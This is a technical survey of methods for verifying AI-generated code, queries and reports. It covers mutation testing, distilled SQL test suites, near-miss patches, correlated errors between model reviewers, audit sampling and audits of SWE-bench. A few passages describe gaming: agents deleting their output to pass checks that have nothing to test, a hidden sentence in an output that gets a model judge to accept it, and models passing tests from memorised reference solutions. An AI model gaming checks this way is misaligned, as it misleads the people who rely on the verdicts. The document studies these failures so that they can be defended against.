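Here pₒ is the share of attempts on which the two verdicts agree, and pₑ is the share on which they would agree by chance, given how often each verifier passes an attempt. If 90 of 100 attempts are wrong, a verifier that rejects everything agrees with the official one 90% of the time. Chance agreement is also 90%, so kappa is 0. The scores below count a missing verdict as a disagreement.

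A harness is the software that gives a language model its tools and instructions. Veritas is the OpenCode harness with three additions: the evidence list with its rules, a library of domain rules, and nine principles for writing verifiers. The plain harnesses received the task and a description of the verifier's inputs and outputs. All of them used the model GLM-5.2.

| Benchmark | Best plain harness | Veritas |
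|---|---|---|
| τ²-bench | 0.726 (Claude Code) | 0.787 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 0.693 (pi) | 0.720 |
| Terminal-Bench | 0.387 (Codex) | 0.465 |
| TB-Science | 0.474 (OpenCode) | 0.548 |

Veritas leads by 0.061 on τ²-bench, but two runs of plain Claude Code on that benchmark differed by 0.083, so this lead alone could be chance. Veritas leads on all four benchmarks, which makes a modest real advantage more likely, especially because the researchers added the last two only after fixing the design. The advantage depends on the model. With GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's own Codex harness did better than Veritas on all three benchmarks the researchers could compare.

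They then removed one addition at a time on τ²-bench:

| Version | Kappa |
|---|---|
| Full Veritas | 0.787 |
| Without the evidence list and its rules | 0.726 |
| Without the library of domain rules | 0.472 |
| Without the writing principles | 0.250 |
| Without all three (plain OpenCode) | 0.563 |

The library supplies requirements that the task leaves out. In one task, an airline customer with silver status asks for a cheap flight with all her free baggage. Claude Code alone looked at past bookings, found none with a bag at that fare, and wrote a verifier that rejected a correct booking with one free bag. With Veritas's additions, Claude Code found a rule about silver members' baggage on a more expensive fare, inferred an allowance of one bag, and accepted the booking.

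However, the library's airline rules come from other τ²-bench tasks, and its banking entries are the titles of the benchmark's own policy documents. The plain harnesses had neither, so part of Veritas's lead on τ²-bench probably comes from having more information about the benchmark. That part of the lead is weak evidence of how Veritas would do for a company whose rules nobody has collected.

The evidence list, which is closest to a scope table, made less difference. Removing it lowered the score on τ²-bench by 0.061, which is again within the variation between runs. On SWE-bench Verified, removing it lowered kappa from 0.741 to 0.579, mainly because the number of attempts without a verdict rose from 15 to 46. On attempts with a verdict, kappa fell only from 0.807 to 0.779. Listing the evidence seems to help a model produce a working verifier more than it helps the verifier judge attempts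 accurately.

Without the writing principles, the model added more conditions and rejected more correct attempts. One of these principles is to use the weakest comparison that still separates right attempts from wrong ones. Even the full version errs mostly by being too strict. On Terminal-Bench, it accepted only 45% of the reference solutions, although only 7 of 189 attempts lacked a verdict. It rejected 97% of the runs in which the agent did nothing, and 89% of the wrong attempts that the researchers made by cutting short or corrupting a correct one.

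### Checks that pass when there is nothing to check

A row in a scope table can name both evidence and a check and still leave the requirement untested, because ordinary checks, like the contracts without postconditions, can pass when they have nothing to test. If an agent retries until it passes, such a check rewards it for deleting its output.

One of their checks, for a set of accounts that an agent had to repair, required that debits equal credits and that every transaction have a category. An empty ledger passes, because 0 equals 0 and no transaction lacks a category. The prompt prohibited deleting rows, but no check enforced this. A scope table would have listed that prohibition in its own row, with "None" under "Deciding check". The corrected check requires every original transaction to be present, which also catches an agent that deletes only the awkward ones.

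A check can also find nothing to test because of a gap in the check itself. Another program looked for invented court cases in legal documents. It read a file of known law reporters (the series that publish court decisions), searched the document for citations to those reporters and looked up each one. An invented case from a reporter missing from the file passed because the program didn't recognise it as a citation. Invented cases are probably more likely than real ones to name an unfamiliar reporter, so the program was especially likely to miss the citations it was meant to catch. Its documentation nevertheless said it would flag any citation that wasn't a real case.

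A better program would search for anything that looks like a citation and list as unchecked any that it can't look up. It shouldn't reject them all, because real cases also appear in reporters that the file lacks. Bhardwaj and colleagues say of their reference files in general that absence from the file isn't evidence that something doesn't exist.

The researchers found 47 defects in their own checks, all of which had passed review. They attribute every defect to vacuity, which seems too broad, since 2 of the 47 made checks reject correct work. After the repairs, the checks accepted none of 209 deliberately spoiled outputs, but most of these were blank or contained only filler. The researchers then tried new spoiled outputs that kept their structure but lost their content, such as documents with headings and nothing beneath them. The checks accepted 23.3% of these, so requiring that something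 be present removes only the crudest vacuous passes.

### Pairing each check with a level of the specification

Separate checks can all pass even when the parts don't fit together. *VReAct* (Afoud and Wu, 2026) pairs each verifier with one level of the specification to try to prevent this, as in the V-model of software engineering. Its example is a bug that removes the time zone from timestamps.

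| Level | What its verifier examines | In the timestamp example |
|---|---|---|
| A single step | The result of that step | The edited file parses and passes its own tests |
| The plan that divides the task into steps | Whether the results fit together | The rest of the project's tests still pass |
| The user's request | The final output | The test for the reported bug passes, and a model judges whether the patch fixes the bug or merely satisfies the test |

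A rejection identifies the level where the work went wrong, so the agent can redo only that part. After a fixed number of rejections, the system stops and reports which level failed instead of delivering a doubtful answer.

Afoud and Wu built the top and bottom levels but not the middle one, which let an error through in one of their runs. The agent had to identify the son of an Italian navigator. The second step of its plan returned a person, but the third step was to find who had explored the east coast of "the region" found in the second. The agent answered "Lieutenant James Cook". The verifier for single steps accepted every answer because each was of the expected type and appeared in a source. A verifier for the plan could have detected the mismatch between the second and third steps.

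This example is better evidence for the design than the pilot's scores are. The version with checks and no planning answered correctly in eight of ten runs, and the version without checks answered correctly in none. But the ten runs were five questions asked twice, and the second pass with checks repeated the first exactly. The version with checks also stopped the agent from repeating the same action, which may explain the whole difference.

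### Disabling a verifier's refusals one at a time

A requirement marked "decided" needs a check that really does reject outputs that violate it. Hill (2026), in *Four Ways to Forge a Bundle My Own Verifier Calls Clean*, tested this on a verifier he had written himself. It examines packages of evaluation results and recalculates their headline numbers from the enclosed files. After an outside engineer showed that it accepted false numbers, Hill asked how many of its reasons for refusal anyone had ever tested. His method has four steps:

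1. List every statement in the verifier that records a reason for refusing a package.
2. Disable one of them.
3. Run the test suite, a valid package and a collection of tampered packages.
4. If every result is as before, record that the tests would not notice the loss of this refusal. Then restore it and disable the next.

| Version of the verifier and its tests | Refusals whose loss the tests noticed |
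|---|---|
| Before any changes | 37 of 112 (33%) |
| After Hill fixed four known flaws | 39 of 119 (33%) |
| After he added tests for individual refusals | 112 of 119 (94%) |

The other 75 refusals in the original version may have worked, but the tests would still have passed if they had stopped working. Fixing the four flaws added seven refusals, most of them untested, and the tests still covered 37 of the older ones. The rise to 94% is partly by design, because Hill wrote the new tests to detect exactly these deletions. The study covers one verifier, so the 33% isn't an estimate for others.

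The first measurement after the fixes gave a perfect 119 of 119. The test suite had already been failing before Hill disabled anything, so every deletion appeared to have caused a test failure. His tool now starts measuring only if all the tests pass on the unaltered verifier.

### Requirements that nobody listed

This method can't detect that a refusal is missing. Three of the four flaws Hill had found by hand involved refusals that could have been removed without any test failing. The fourth was that no rule required every file in a package to have a check, so there was no refusal to disable. Hill added the rule, and the verifier now refuses any package that contains an evidence file with no check.

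The shop could adopt a similar rule for its report. A program can list every sentence and figure and mark those that no check has examined. This works because every item to be listed is in the report itself, but there is no such complete source for the requirements. If nobody remembers that customers returned some of the goods, the scope table will have no row for refunds, and it can look complete with every row marked "Decided".

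The person who wrote a check also has trouble describing its limits. Before their larger search, Bhardwaj and colleagues had found six defects by reading their checks and trying them on examples. Four of the defects let wrong work through, and the documentation mentioned three of those. The other two caused correct work to be rejected, and the documentation mentioned neither. Six cases are too few to establish a rate. The pattern is plausible, though, because people often know which errors they decided not to catch but usually never imagined the correct outputs that their check rejects.

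New rows therefore tend to come from outside sources, such as the engineer who examined Hill's verifier or the other task from which Veritas borrowed the baggage rule. The shop's accountant would probably think of refunds within a minute of seeing the table.

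## Generating tests that separate right outputs from near misses

If the accountant adds refunds to the scope table, somebody still has to write a test for them, and a weak test may accept the same wrong reports as no test. One way to judge a test suite is by the plausible wrong outputs it rejects. The three neat tests for `dedupe` accepted the version that sorts, but the single list [3, 1, 3] showed that it was wrong. The sorting version is a near miss, a wrong output that differs only slightly from a correct one. A semantic test is built to separate right behaviour from near misses, rather than merely to run the code.

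### Mutation score and line coverage

Mutation testing measures how well a test suite separates them. A tool makes small changes to correct code, and each changed version is a mutant. The suite "kills" a mutant if at least one test fails on it. Some mutants behave exactly like the original, so no test can kill them, and these equivalent mutants don't count. *Benchmarking LLMs for Unit Test Generation from Real-World Functions* (2025) uses the standard definition:

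mutation score = mutants killed / mutants that are not equivalent.

A correct version of `dedupe` provides an example:

```python
def dedupe(xs: list[int]) -> list[int]:
    result = []
    for x in xs:
        if x not in result:
            result.append(x)
    return result
```

| Mutant | What it does | Three neat tests | With [3, 1, 3] added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drops the `if` | Keeps every duplicate | kill it | kill it |
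| Inserts each new number at the front | Reverses the order | kill it | kill it |
| Compares `x` only with the last number kept | Removes a duplicate only if it directly follows its twin | miss it | kill it |
| Sorts the result | Loses the original order | miss it | kill it |
| Returns a copy of the result | The same as the original | equivalent | equivalent |

The neat tests kill two of the four mutants that count, for a mutation score of 50%. Adding the extra list raises the score to 100%. Line coverage is 100% with or without the extra list, because [1, 1, 2] alone runs every line.

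The difference between coverage and mutation score can be even larger in real test suites. *Mutation-Guided Unit Test Generation with a Large Language Model* (2025) found suites with 100% coverage and a mutation score of only 4%. In *Mutation-Guided LLM-based Test Generation at Meta* (2025), some tests killed a mutant that no other test had killed, and 49% of these tests added no line coverage. A tool that kept only tests that raise coverage would have discarded that 49%.

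Mutation score requires every test to pass on the original code, so it excludes the tests that expose bugs already in that code. This is a serious limit for AI-written code, because a user who has just received a program from a coding assistant usually doesn't know yet whether it is right. Zhao, Zhou and Cohen (2026), in *Do Coverage and Mutation Scores of LLM-Generated Test Suites Correlate with Their Effectiveness?*, had 11 models write over 100,000 tests for Java methods with known bugs. When the models saw the repaired code, coverage and mutation score both helped to show which models' tests would catch real bugs. When the models saw the buggy code, coverage was no longer reliable and mutation score couldn't be used.

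A single score also doesn't show which near misses get through. *Beyond Coverage and Mutation* (Shi, Luo and colleagues, 2026) examined tests by GPT-5.4 and three other models for 895 complex Java functions. The tests that ran covered true-or-false inputs in over 93% of cases, but negative numbers in only 23.8%, missing values in 34.8% and empty inputs in 38.8%. They were weakest on error handling, where they scored 0.10 out of 1 for detecting changes. Human testers also concentrate on normal inputs, so a second, human-written suite may have many of the same gaps.

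### Distilled test suites for SQL

For a query, a semantic test is a database on which the right query and a near miss return different results. Zhong, Yu and Klein (2020), in *Semantic Evaluation for Text-to-SQL with Distilled Test Suites*, showed how to generate such databases from the reference query:

1. Create "neighbor queries" by changing one thing in the reference, such as a number, a comparison sign or a column name, or by deleting a part of it.
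2. Generate a random database that fits the schema.
3. Run the reference and its neighbors on that database. Keep the database if it separates a neighbor that no database kept so far has separated.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 many times.

The remaining databases form the distilled test suite. A generated query passes if it returns the same result as the reference query on all of them.

Suppose the reference lists employees who earn more than 50,000, with the filter `salary > 50000`. The procedure might go like this:

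| Salaries in the random database | Neighbors separated for the first time | Keep it? |
|---|---|---|
| 60,000 | `salary < 50000` | Yes |
| 60,000 and 40,000 | No salary filter | Yes |
| 70,000 and 30,000 | None | No |
| 50,000 | `salary >= 50000` and `salary > 49999` | Yes |
| 50,001 | `salary > 50001` | Yes |

The row at 40,000 exposes the missing filter, because a query without the filter returns that employee and the reference query doesn't. The row at exactly 50,000 distinguishes "above 50,000" from "at least 50,000". Random data would almost never contain that value, because the generator draws whole numbers from a range of about 18 billion billion. The generator therefore mixes in the constants from the reference query and values close to them.

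Zhong and colleagues built test suites for the 1,034 questions in Spider's development set, with an average of 94 neighbors per reference query. The databases supplied with Spider failed to separate 5% of the neighbors from their references. After 1,000 random databases per schema, less than 1% remained unseparated, and many of those were equivalent to the reference. One that was not equivalent counted the dogs at or below the average age instead of only those below it, so its result differs from the reference's only when the database contains a dog of exactly average age.

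They then rescored 21 text-to-SQL systems. Checking each query only on Spider's own database had overstated the systems' accuracy by an average of 6.5 percentage points and by as much as 9.0. On the hardest questions, the average overstatement was 11.0 points. The ranking of the systems hardly changed overall, but it changed noticeably on the hardest questions.

These figures probably miss some wrong queries. Spider's official metric ignored constants, so for a fair comparison the researchers also passed a query if replacing its constants with the reference's made it correct. A query for salaries above 60,000 would have passed even if the reference used a different threshold. The researchers also read 100 queries that the suites had accepted and the official metric had rejected. All 100 were equivalent to the reference, so the true error rate for such queries is probably below 3%.

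A suite built from the reference can still miss a condition that only the generated query contains. If a query adds `AND name != 'Smith'`, it will pass unless one of the random databases contains a well-paid person named Smith. Zhong and colleagues never saw a model make such a mistake, but warned that this could change once researchers optimised for their metric.

Published test suites cover eleven datasets, but some recent work still scores queries without them. BIRD's official procedure, as *ReToolSQL* (2026) describes it, runs both queries on the same single database. It also compares the results as sets, which discards repeated rows, so no choice of database could distinguish a result with duplicates from the same result without them. *DexterSQL* (2026) reports plain execution accuracy for both Spider and BIRD. *BIRD-INTERACT* (2025) comes closer to the test-suite approach by giving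 each sub-task its own executable test cases, though how many wrong answers those reject depends on who wrote them.

### Writing wrong patches to find weak tests

A software project has no schema from which a program could generate random inputs. *SWE-ABS* therefore uses a language model, GPT-5, to write both the near misses and the tests for SWE-bench tasks:

1. GPT-5 reads the issue, the reference patch and the original tests, and writes more tests.
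2. It looks for tests that depend on details of the reference patch, such as the exact wording of an error message, and loosens them.
3. A program finds the code that the patch affects, a technique called slicing. It starts from the changed lines and adds the earlier lines that set the variables they use and the later lines that use the variables they set. It stays within the same function or class.
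4. GPT-5 writes tests for any of those lines that no test runs yet.
5. It writes up to two wrong patches that pass the original tests. Three model verdicts decide by majority whether each patch is relevant to the issue and whether it really behaves differently from the reference.
6. If a wrong patch also passes the new tests, GPT-5 writes another test that the reference passes and the wrong patch fails. If a patch equivalent to the reference fails, GPT-5 loosens the test responsible.

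One task concerns a file format in which "NO" marks a missing value, in capitals or small letters. The reference patch converts each value to capitals before comparing it. GPT-5's nearly correct patch accepts "NO" and "no" but not "No". It passed the existing tests because they used only those two spellings, but it fails a test that uses "No".

With these tests, the researchers rejected 2,184 of 11,041 patches that had passed SWE-bench Verified, all from the top 30 agents at the end of 2025. At least one patch failed on 251 of the 500 tasks, compared with 10 when they used the tests from UTBoost. They also measured how much each stage contributed:

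| Tests used | Tasks on which a passing patch now fails | Average fall in an agent's score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5's first tests | 190 | 10.3 points |
| With tests for lines not yet run | 198 | 11.3 points |
| With tests against wrong patches | 251 | 14.6 points |

Most of the effect came from asking a model for more tests. Targeting unexecuted lines then added 8 tasks, and targeting near misses added 53. This is fairly good evidence that near misses are the better target, but the researchers didn't put the same extra effort into more ordinary tests, which might also have found some of the 53.

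All 30 agents changed places in the ranking. The leader, TRAE with the model Doubao-Seed-Code, dropped from 78.8% to 62.2% and finished fifth, while live-SWE-agent with Gemini 3 Pro rose from second to first with 65.4%. An older version of TRAE fell from 7th to 18th. The agents had started within 8.4 points of each other, so modest differences were enough to reorder them. The old and new rankings still had a correlation of 0.82.

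Harder tasks don't necessarily come with better tests. On SWE-bench Pro, where the best agent solved only 45.9% of the tasks, the same procedure exposed wrong patches on 97 of 150 tasks sampled from those that at least one agent had passed.

### Checks that need no expected answer

Every test so far compares an output with an expected result. Property-based testing instead checks a condition that must hold for any input, usually by trying hundreds of random inputs. The sorting version of `dedupe` satisfies the two obvious properties, that no number is repeated and none is missing. On [3, 1], it fails a third property, that the numbers in the result occur in the input in the same order. But a version that keeps the last appearance of each number instead of the first satisfies all three, so a list of properties can be incomplete just as a contract can.

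Business software has many properties that should hold for any input. *From Dead Code and Static Requirements to Working Engines* had agents build accounting and similar systems from written specifications. After every document, the graders checked that rules such as "the ledger must balance" still held. Amounts were in whole cents, and a one-cent difference was a failure. The balance rule applies to any set of transactions, but software that records nothing would also pass it, because an empty ledger balances.

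Metamorphic testing instead checks a relation between two runs. For example, splitting an order into two parcels shouldn't change the shop's total order value. A tester can run the query, add a second shipment for order A and run it again. The faulty join returns 150 and then 250, so the tester can tell it is wrong without knowing that the right total is 150. However, a query that always returned 0 would pass this test.

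If nobody can think of a suitable property or relation, a developer can ask a model for several programs and compare them. Valentin, Madadi and colleagues (2026), in *Incoherence as Oracle-less Measure of Error in LLM-Based Code Generation*, worked out what disagreement between the programs implies. Let E be the probability that a generated program gives a wrong output on a random input, and I the probability that two independently generated programs give different outputs on it. If the outputs differ, at least one is wrong, so I can't exceed the probability that the first is wrong plus the probability that the second is:

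I ≤ 2E, and therefore E ≥ I/2.

If two programs disagree on 10% of inputs, at least one is wrong on each of those inputs, so their average error rate is at least 5%. Suppose 60% of a model's `dedupe` programs correctly keep the order and 40% sort. On a list such as [3, 1, 3], two programs picked at random disagree with probability 2 × 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.48, which implies an error rate of at least 24%. The true rate is 40%. But if all the programs sort, they never disagree, even though all of them are wrong.

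Valentin and colleagues tested 16 models on two sets of short Python tasks, MBPP and HumanEval. Each model wrote ten programs per task, which the researchers ran on 1,000 generated inputs. Disagreement between a task's programs revealed 69% of the tasks with errors on MBPP and 66% on HumanEval. The researchers also ranked the models by the share of tasks with disagreement and by the share with errors against the reference programs. The two rankings had correlations of 0.92 and 0.94 on the two task sets. The models ranged from GPT-3.5 Turbo to Claude 4 Opus, so some of this correlation comes from differences in quality that almost any measure would detect. Distinguishing among the best few models is harder.

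Generating more programs catches more errors. With GPT-4o on MBPP, two programs revealed errors in 40% of the tasks that had them, ten in 72% and fifty in 81%, while the cost of generating the programs rose from about $2 to $44. More varied programs also help, and detection rose from 54% to 81% when the researchers raised the temperature, a setting that makes a model's output more random, from 0.2 to 1.0.

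Agreement among a model's programs is much weaker evidence that they are right than disagreement is that one is wrong. On MBPP tasks where a model's programs never disagreed, their outputs were wrong 19% of the time on average, compared with 30% across all tasks. On HumanEval the figures were 5% and 11%. Disagreement is also a sure sign of an error only if each input has just one right output. If two people tie for oldest, one correct program may name both and another only the first. Rewarding a model in training for avoiding disagreement would also work poorly, because it could write the same wrong program every time.

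### Where the expected result comes from

In the Java study, Shi and colleagues attribute 15.6% of test failures to tests whose expected result was wrong. They could identify these errors because they assumed the functions being tested were correct. If a program and its test are based on the same misreading of the task, the test passes even though both are wrong.

Distilled suites and *SWE-ABS* take their expected results from a reference instead, which protects them from the model's misreadings but not from the reference's mistakes. Better databases can make a wrong reference more harmful. The BIRD reference query that counts rows instead of distinct cities gives the right number for Orange County, so a correct query passes on BIRD's own data. A distilled suite would probably include a database in which a city appears twice, and would then reject the correct query and accept one that repeats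 the mistake. BIRD's references should be repaired before its tests are strengthened, because so many of them are faulty.

Even a correct reference contains choices that the task didn't require. *SWE-ABS* instructs GPT-5 to adjust the inputs or expected output of any test that fails on the reference patch until the test passes. Anything the reference happens to do can therefore become a requirement. One issue reported that the testing tool pytest crashed when displaying certain binary values. The reference patch fixed the crash and also shortened the displayed text to 42 characters. A generated test required at most 42 characters, so it would reject a correct fix that used pytest's usual limit of 240.

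Steps 2 and 6 loosen the tests to prevent this, but that didn't always work. The researchers inspected all 500 tasks, found tests tied to the reference in 53 (10.6%), and corrected those tests by hand. The 10.6% is a share of tasks, so it doesn't measure what share of correct patches the uncorrected tests would have rejected. Leaving out the 53 tasks reduces the number of rejected patches from 2,184 to 1,683, or 15.2% of all patches tested, which is the safer figure.

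Some of the remaining rejections are also debatable. In one Django task, the reference converts a database password to text before passing it on, and 25 agent patches don't. Those patches work for text passwords but fail if somebody entered the password as a number. The original tests used only text, and the issue as the paper summarises it doesn't mention numbers. A maintainer could reasonably call this a bug or decide that numeric passwords don't need support.

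It is unsafe to validate tests by running the same reference program that generated their expected results, because that program will pass even if it is wrong. *From Dead Code and Static Requirements to Working Engines* describes such a case in a task on industrial control software, where the reference handled a delay differently from the worked example in its own specification. The error was discovered only when programs from three models produced identical logs that were one step ahead of the reference. The researchers recommend storing at least one expected result that a person has worked out by hand from the specification.

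They also investigate when separately written programs agree with each other but not with the reference. In another task, three models calculated identical foreign-currency amounts that differed from the reference, which used a scale factor that the specification never defined. In a third case, four programs agreed on an answer that differed from the reference, but the reference was right. The task's generator had repaired a shape with a self-crossing outline before measuring its area, and the grading code hadn't. A majority vote would have replaced a correct answer with a wrong one, so a person has to look at each disagreement.

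### Altered claims and altered sources

The near-miss idea could also test a citation checker. Start with a sentence that the source supports, such as "Symptoms fell by 12% in a subgroup of 40 patients, but the fall was not statistically significant." Then change one thing at a time:

| Altered claim | Should the checker accept it? |
|---|---|
| Symptoms fell by 21% in a subgroup of 40 patients, but the fall was not statistically significant | No |
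| Symptoms fell by 12%, but the fall was not statistically significant | No, because it drops the subgroup |
| Symptoms fell by 12% in a subgroup of 40 patients, and the fall was statistically significant | No |
| Symptoms fell by 12% among 40 patients in a subgroup, a change that was not statistically significant | Yes, because the meaning is the same |

The checker's mutation score would be the share of wrong versions it rejects. A checker that overlooks every dropped qualification would score lower, because a fixed share of the wrong versions would contain that error.

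Zhong and colleagues say their method can be used beyond SQL if there are near misses that are close to the reference but different in meaning, and if a program can generate inputs and run the candidates on them. Claims in a report have such near misses, but a program can't run two claims to show that they differ, as it can with two queries. Somebody has to read them and judge whether they mean the same thing. In *SWE-ABS*, model verdicts on whether a patch was equivalent matched human labels in 98 of 100 cases, but that figure may not carry over to prose, since patches can also be run.

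A tester could also keep the claim and alter the source. If the tester changes 12% to 8% in the trial's text, the checker's verdict should change from "support" to "not support". A checker that still accepts the claim is probably just matching the topic or using information about the trial from its training data. Because this is a metamorphic test, the tester doesn't need to know the drug's true effect.

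The available measurements come from related problems, and their results are mixed. Veritas wrote verifiers that rejected 89% of deliberately damaged attempts at command-line tasks, while Bhardwaj and colleagues' repaired checks accepted 23.3% of outputs that kept their structure but lost their content. Those alterations were cruder than a missing subgroup, so we can't predict from either figure how well a citation checker would do on the table above.

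## Auditing accepted outputs and the checks themselves

Even tests designed to catch near misses accept some wrong outputs, so many developers add a second check, often a review by a person or another model. An audit is a separate judgement of whether a verifier, or an output it has accepted, is correct. It adds little if it overlooks the same errors as the verifier.

### When a second check adds information

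Suppose a test suite accepts 20% of wrong outputs and a reviewer accepts 30%. If their mistakes are independent, the reviewer also accepts 30% of the wrong outputs that passed the tests, so 0.20 × 0.30 = 6% of all wrong outputs pass both checks. But the reviewer may miss many of the same errors as the tests. If the reviewer accepts 80% of the wrong outputs that passed the tests, 0.20 × 0.80 = 16% of all wrong outputs pass both.

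| Out of 100 wrong outputs | Independent mistakes | Overlapping mistakes |
|---|---|---|
| Both accept | 6 | 16 |
| Only the tests accept | 14 | 4 |
| Only the reviewer accepts | 24 | 14 |
| Both reject | 56 | 66 |

The reviewer accepts 30 of the 100 wrong outputs in either case, so the reviewer's overall error rate can't be used to tell the two cases apart. Suppose the reviewer also accepts 90% of right outputs. If the mistakes are independent, the reviewer's approval triples the odds that an output is right (0.9/0.3). If they overlap, approval raises the odds by only about an eighth (0.9/0.8).

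The errors that different checks miss often overlap because the checks share a wrong assumption. A reviewer who doesn't know that an order can have two shipments will accept the shop's faulty join, just as the tests did when their database had only one shipment per order. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) therefore recommends measuring the overlap directly. A developer could collect wrong outputs that passed the tests and count how many the reviewer accepts.

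### How far models share their mistakes

Using a different model for the review is an easy way to look for different mistakes. *When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026) tested this on 30 programs, tutorials and presentation scripts with 150 planted errors. Claude Opus 4.6 had apparently written all of them. Two reviews by the same model, each in a fresh session, together found 42.7% of the errors. One review by that model and one by a different model together found 56.7%.

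Two reviews by the same model both found 52.2% of the errors that at least one of them found, compared with 37% to 46% for reviews by different models. However, the mixed pair didn't do significantly better than two reviews by GPT-5.4, so the improvement may have come from a stronger reviewer rather than a different one. The cheapest reviewer, Gemini 2.5 Flash, scored no higher than the original model. The records of the same-model reviews also lack the raw model output, so this result needs repeating.

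*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models' errors are correlated, especially among accurate models and among models from the same developer. According to Song, pairs of models on one leaderboard chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time when both were wrong. More accurate models could therefore be less useful as checks on one another.

Studies disagree about how much model judges' errors overlap. *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (2026) compared Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7, and found an average overlap of 16.1% on research tasks and 20.6% on coding tasks. The overlap may be low partly because some judges are stricter than others. On the coding tasks, GPT-5.4 often treated optional conditions as requirements. A strict judge errs mostly by rejecting correct outputs and a lenient one mostly by accepting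 wrong outputs, so their errors rarely coincide. These percentages therefore don't show how often two judges accept the same wrong output.

*Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found much more overlap. Language models repeated nearly all the confident errors of a decision model, a cheaper and faster kind of judge, and combining the two helped only slightly. Some of these shared errors may be faults in the human labels, because the raters sometimes disagreed or may have followed conventions that the grading criteria didn't mention.

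### Requiring both checks to accept

Bhardwaj and colleagues prove a rule for combining two checks that holds however much the checks overlap. If a system accepts an output only when it passes both checks, adding the second check can't increase the share of wrong outputs accepted, and it can't reduce the share of right outputs rejected. The proof is that any wrong output that passes both checks must have passed the first, and any right output that the first check rejects stays rejected.

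If the system accepts an output when either check accepts it, both effects reverse. The table is based on the assumptions that the two checks make mistakes independently, that the tests reject 5% of correct outputs, and that the reviewer rejects 10% of them.

| Rule | Wrong outputs accepted | Right outputs rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Tests alone | 20% | 5% |
| Reviewer alone | 30% | 10% |
| Both must accept | 6% | 14.5% |
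| Either is enough | 44% | 0.5% |

The rule does not depend on the second check being accurate, so it is useful when that check is a language model. An output might contain a hidden sentence that causes the model to accept it, but the output would still have to pass the tests. If either check were enough, that sentence would let the output bypass the tests. The software by Bhardwaj and colleagues therefore lets checks be combined only by requiring all of them to accept.

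However, the rule doesn't guarantee that a larger share of the accepted outputs is right. Suppose 570 right and 80 wrong outputs pass the tests, so 12% of the passes are wrong. A badly designed second check then accepts 40% of the right ones and 80% of the wrong ones, leaving 228 right and 64 wrong. There are fewer accepted errors than before, but 22% of the accepted outputs are now wrong. If the system retries until both checks accept, users will see that higher rate. The second check raises the share of right outputs only if, among outputs that passed the first, it accepts right ones more often than wrong ones.

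### Estimating the error rate from a random sample

Few organisations can afford to audit every accepted output, but a random sample can put a limit on how many are wrong. If a share *p* of all accepted outputs is wrong, the chance that *n* randomly chosen ones are all right is

(1 − p)ⁿ.

If 1% of accepted outputs are wrong, the chance of finding no errors in a sample of 300 is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 4.9%. An auditor who finds no errors in 300 outputs can therefore say with 95% confidence that fewer than about 1% of accepted outputs are wrong. For a sample of *n* outputs with no errors, the limit is roughly 3/*n*.

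| Accepted outputs audited, with no errors found | Upper limit on the error rate (95% confidence) |
|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

If the auditor finds three errors in 300, the limit rises to about 2.6%.

The limit applies only to the generator that produced the sampled outputs. A weaker generator would produce more wrong outputs, and the same check could accept more of them, so a company that switches to one needs a new sample.

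The sample must be random because errors tend to cluster. Suppose the shop has accepted 10,000 queries, 500 of them join orders to shipments, and half of those count some orders twice. The error rate is 2.5%, and a random sample of 300 has about one chance in 2,000 of missing every faulty query. An auditor who picks 300 short, readable queries might never see a join. Auditors who want to find errors quickly can examine suspicious outputs first, but then they can't use the formula to estimate how common errors are.

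A clean record can be misleading without random sampling. The repaired checks by Bhardwaj and colleagues rejected all 209 spoiled outputs in one collection, which would put the share they accept below 1.8%. But the researchers had used the same collection to find and repair the checks' defects, and the 1.8% limit applied only to the kinds of spoiled output it contained. On a new collection, the checks accepted 23.3% of spoiled outputs, with a 95% interval from 14.4% to 35.4%.

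The auditor's judgments must also be correct. If the auditor overlooks 80% of the wrong outputs that passed the tests, as in the earlier example, 300 audits that find no errors only put an upper bound of about 5% on the true error rate. An organisation can estimate how much its auditors miss by secretly adding near misses to the sample. Accurate audit labels matter just as much when a developer uses them to correct training, because more rewards from the verifier can't replace them.

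Auditors also report errors that aren't there. In the new collection, the checks by Bhardwaj and colleagues at first seemed to have accepted 21 of 67 wrong outputs. The researchers examined all 21 and found that 7 weren't known to be wrong. One check, for example, required that no test contain a hard-coded pause. The program that spoiled the outputs had deleted the contents of every function, including the pauses, so the result met the requirement and the check correctly accepted it.

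### OpenAI's audits of SWE-bench

An audit of a verifier checks whether its verdicts match the task. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) describes the audit that produced that benchmark. Three developers rated each of 1,699 SWE-bench tasks, and OpenAI dropped a task if any of the three reported a severe fault. In 61.1% of the tasks, at least one developer thought the tests might reject valid solutions. OpenAI dropped 68.3% of the tasks in total, including those with unclear descriptions or other faults.

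OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (February 2026) reported a new audit of 138 of the 500 remaining tasks. OpenAI chose the 138 because its model o3 had not solved them consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each task independently, and another team checked every fault they reported. At least 59.4% of the audited tasks had serious faults.

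| Fault | Share of the 138 tasks | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The tests require one particular implementation | 35.5% | Tests for the code checker Pylint import a function called `get_annotation`, which the task never mentions |
| The tests require behaviour that the task doesn't describe | 18.8% | A SymPy task describes one bug, but its tests cover three |
| Other faults | 5.1% | |

The 59.4% applies only to the audited tasks, which a strong model kept failing. Such tasks are more likely than others to have unfair tests, so the figure isn't an error rate for the whole benchmark. It corresponds to 82 tasks, or 16.4% of all 500. The true share could be higher than 16.4%, because the audit left out the other 362 tasks.

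All three 2024 reviewers had rated each of these 82 tasks free of severe faults, so three reviews did not provide three independent chances of catching the fault. The later reviewers may also have applied a different standard.

Models sometimes pass unfair tests because they have memorized the reference solution. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. One Django task requires a parameter called `edit_only` that isn't specified in the task description, and the model's written reasoning showed that it had learned about the parameter from Django's release notes. A score on such a task partly measures what was in the model's training data.

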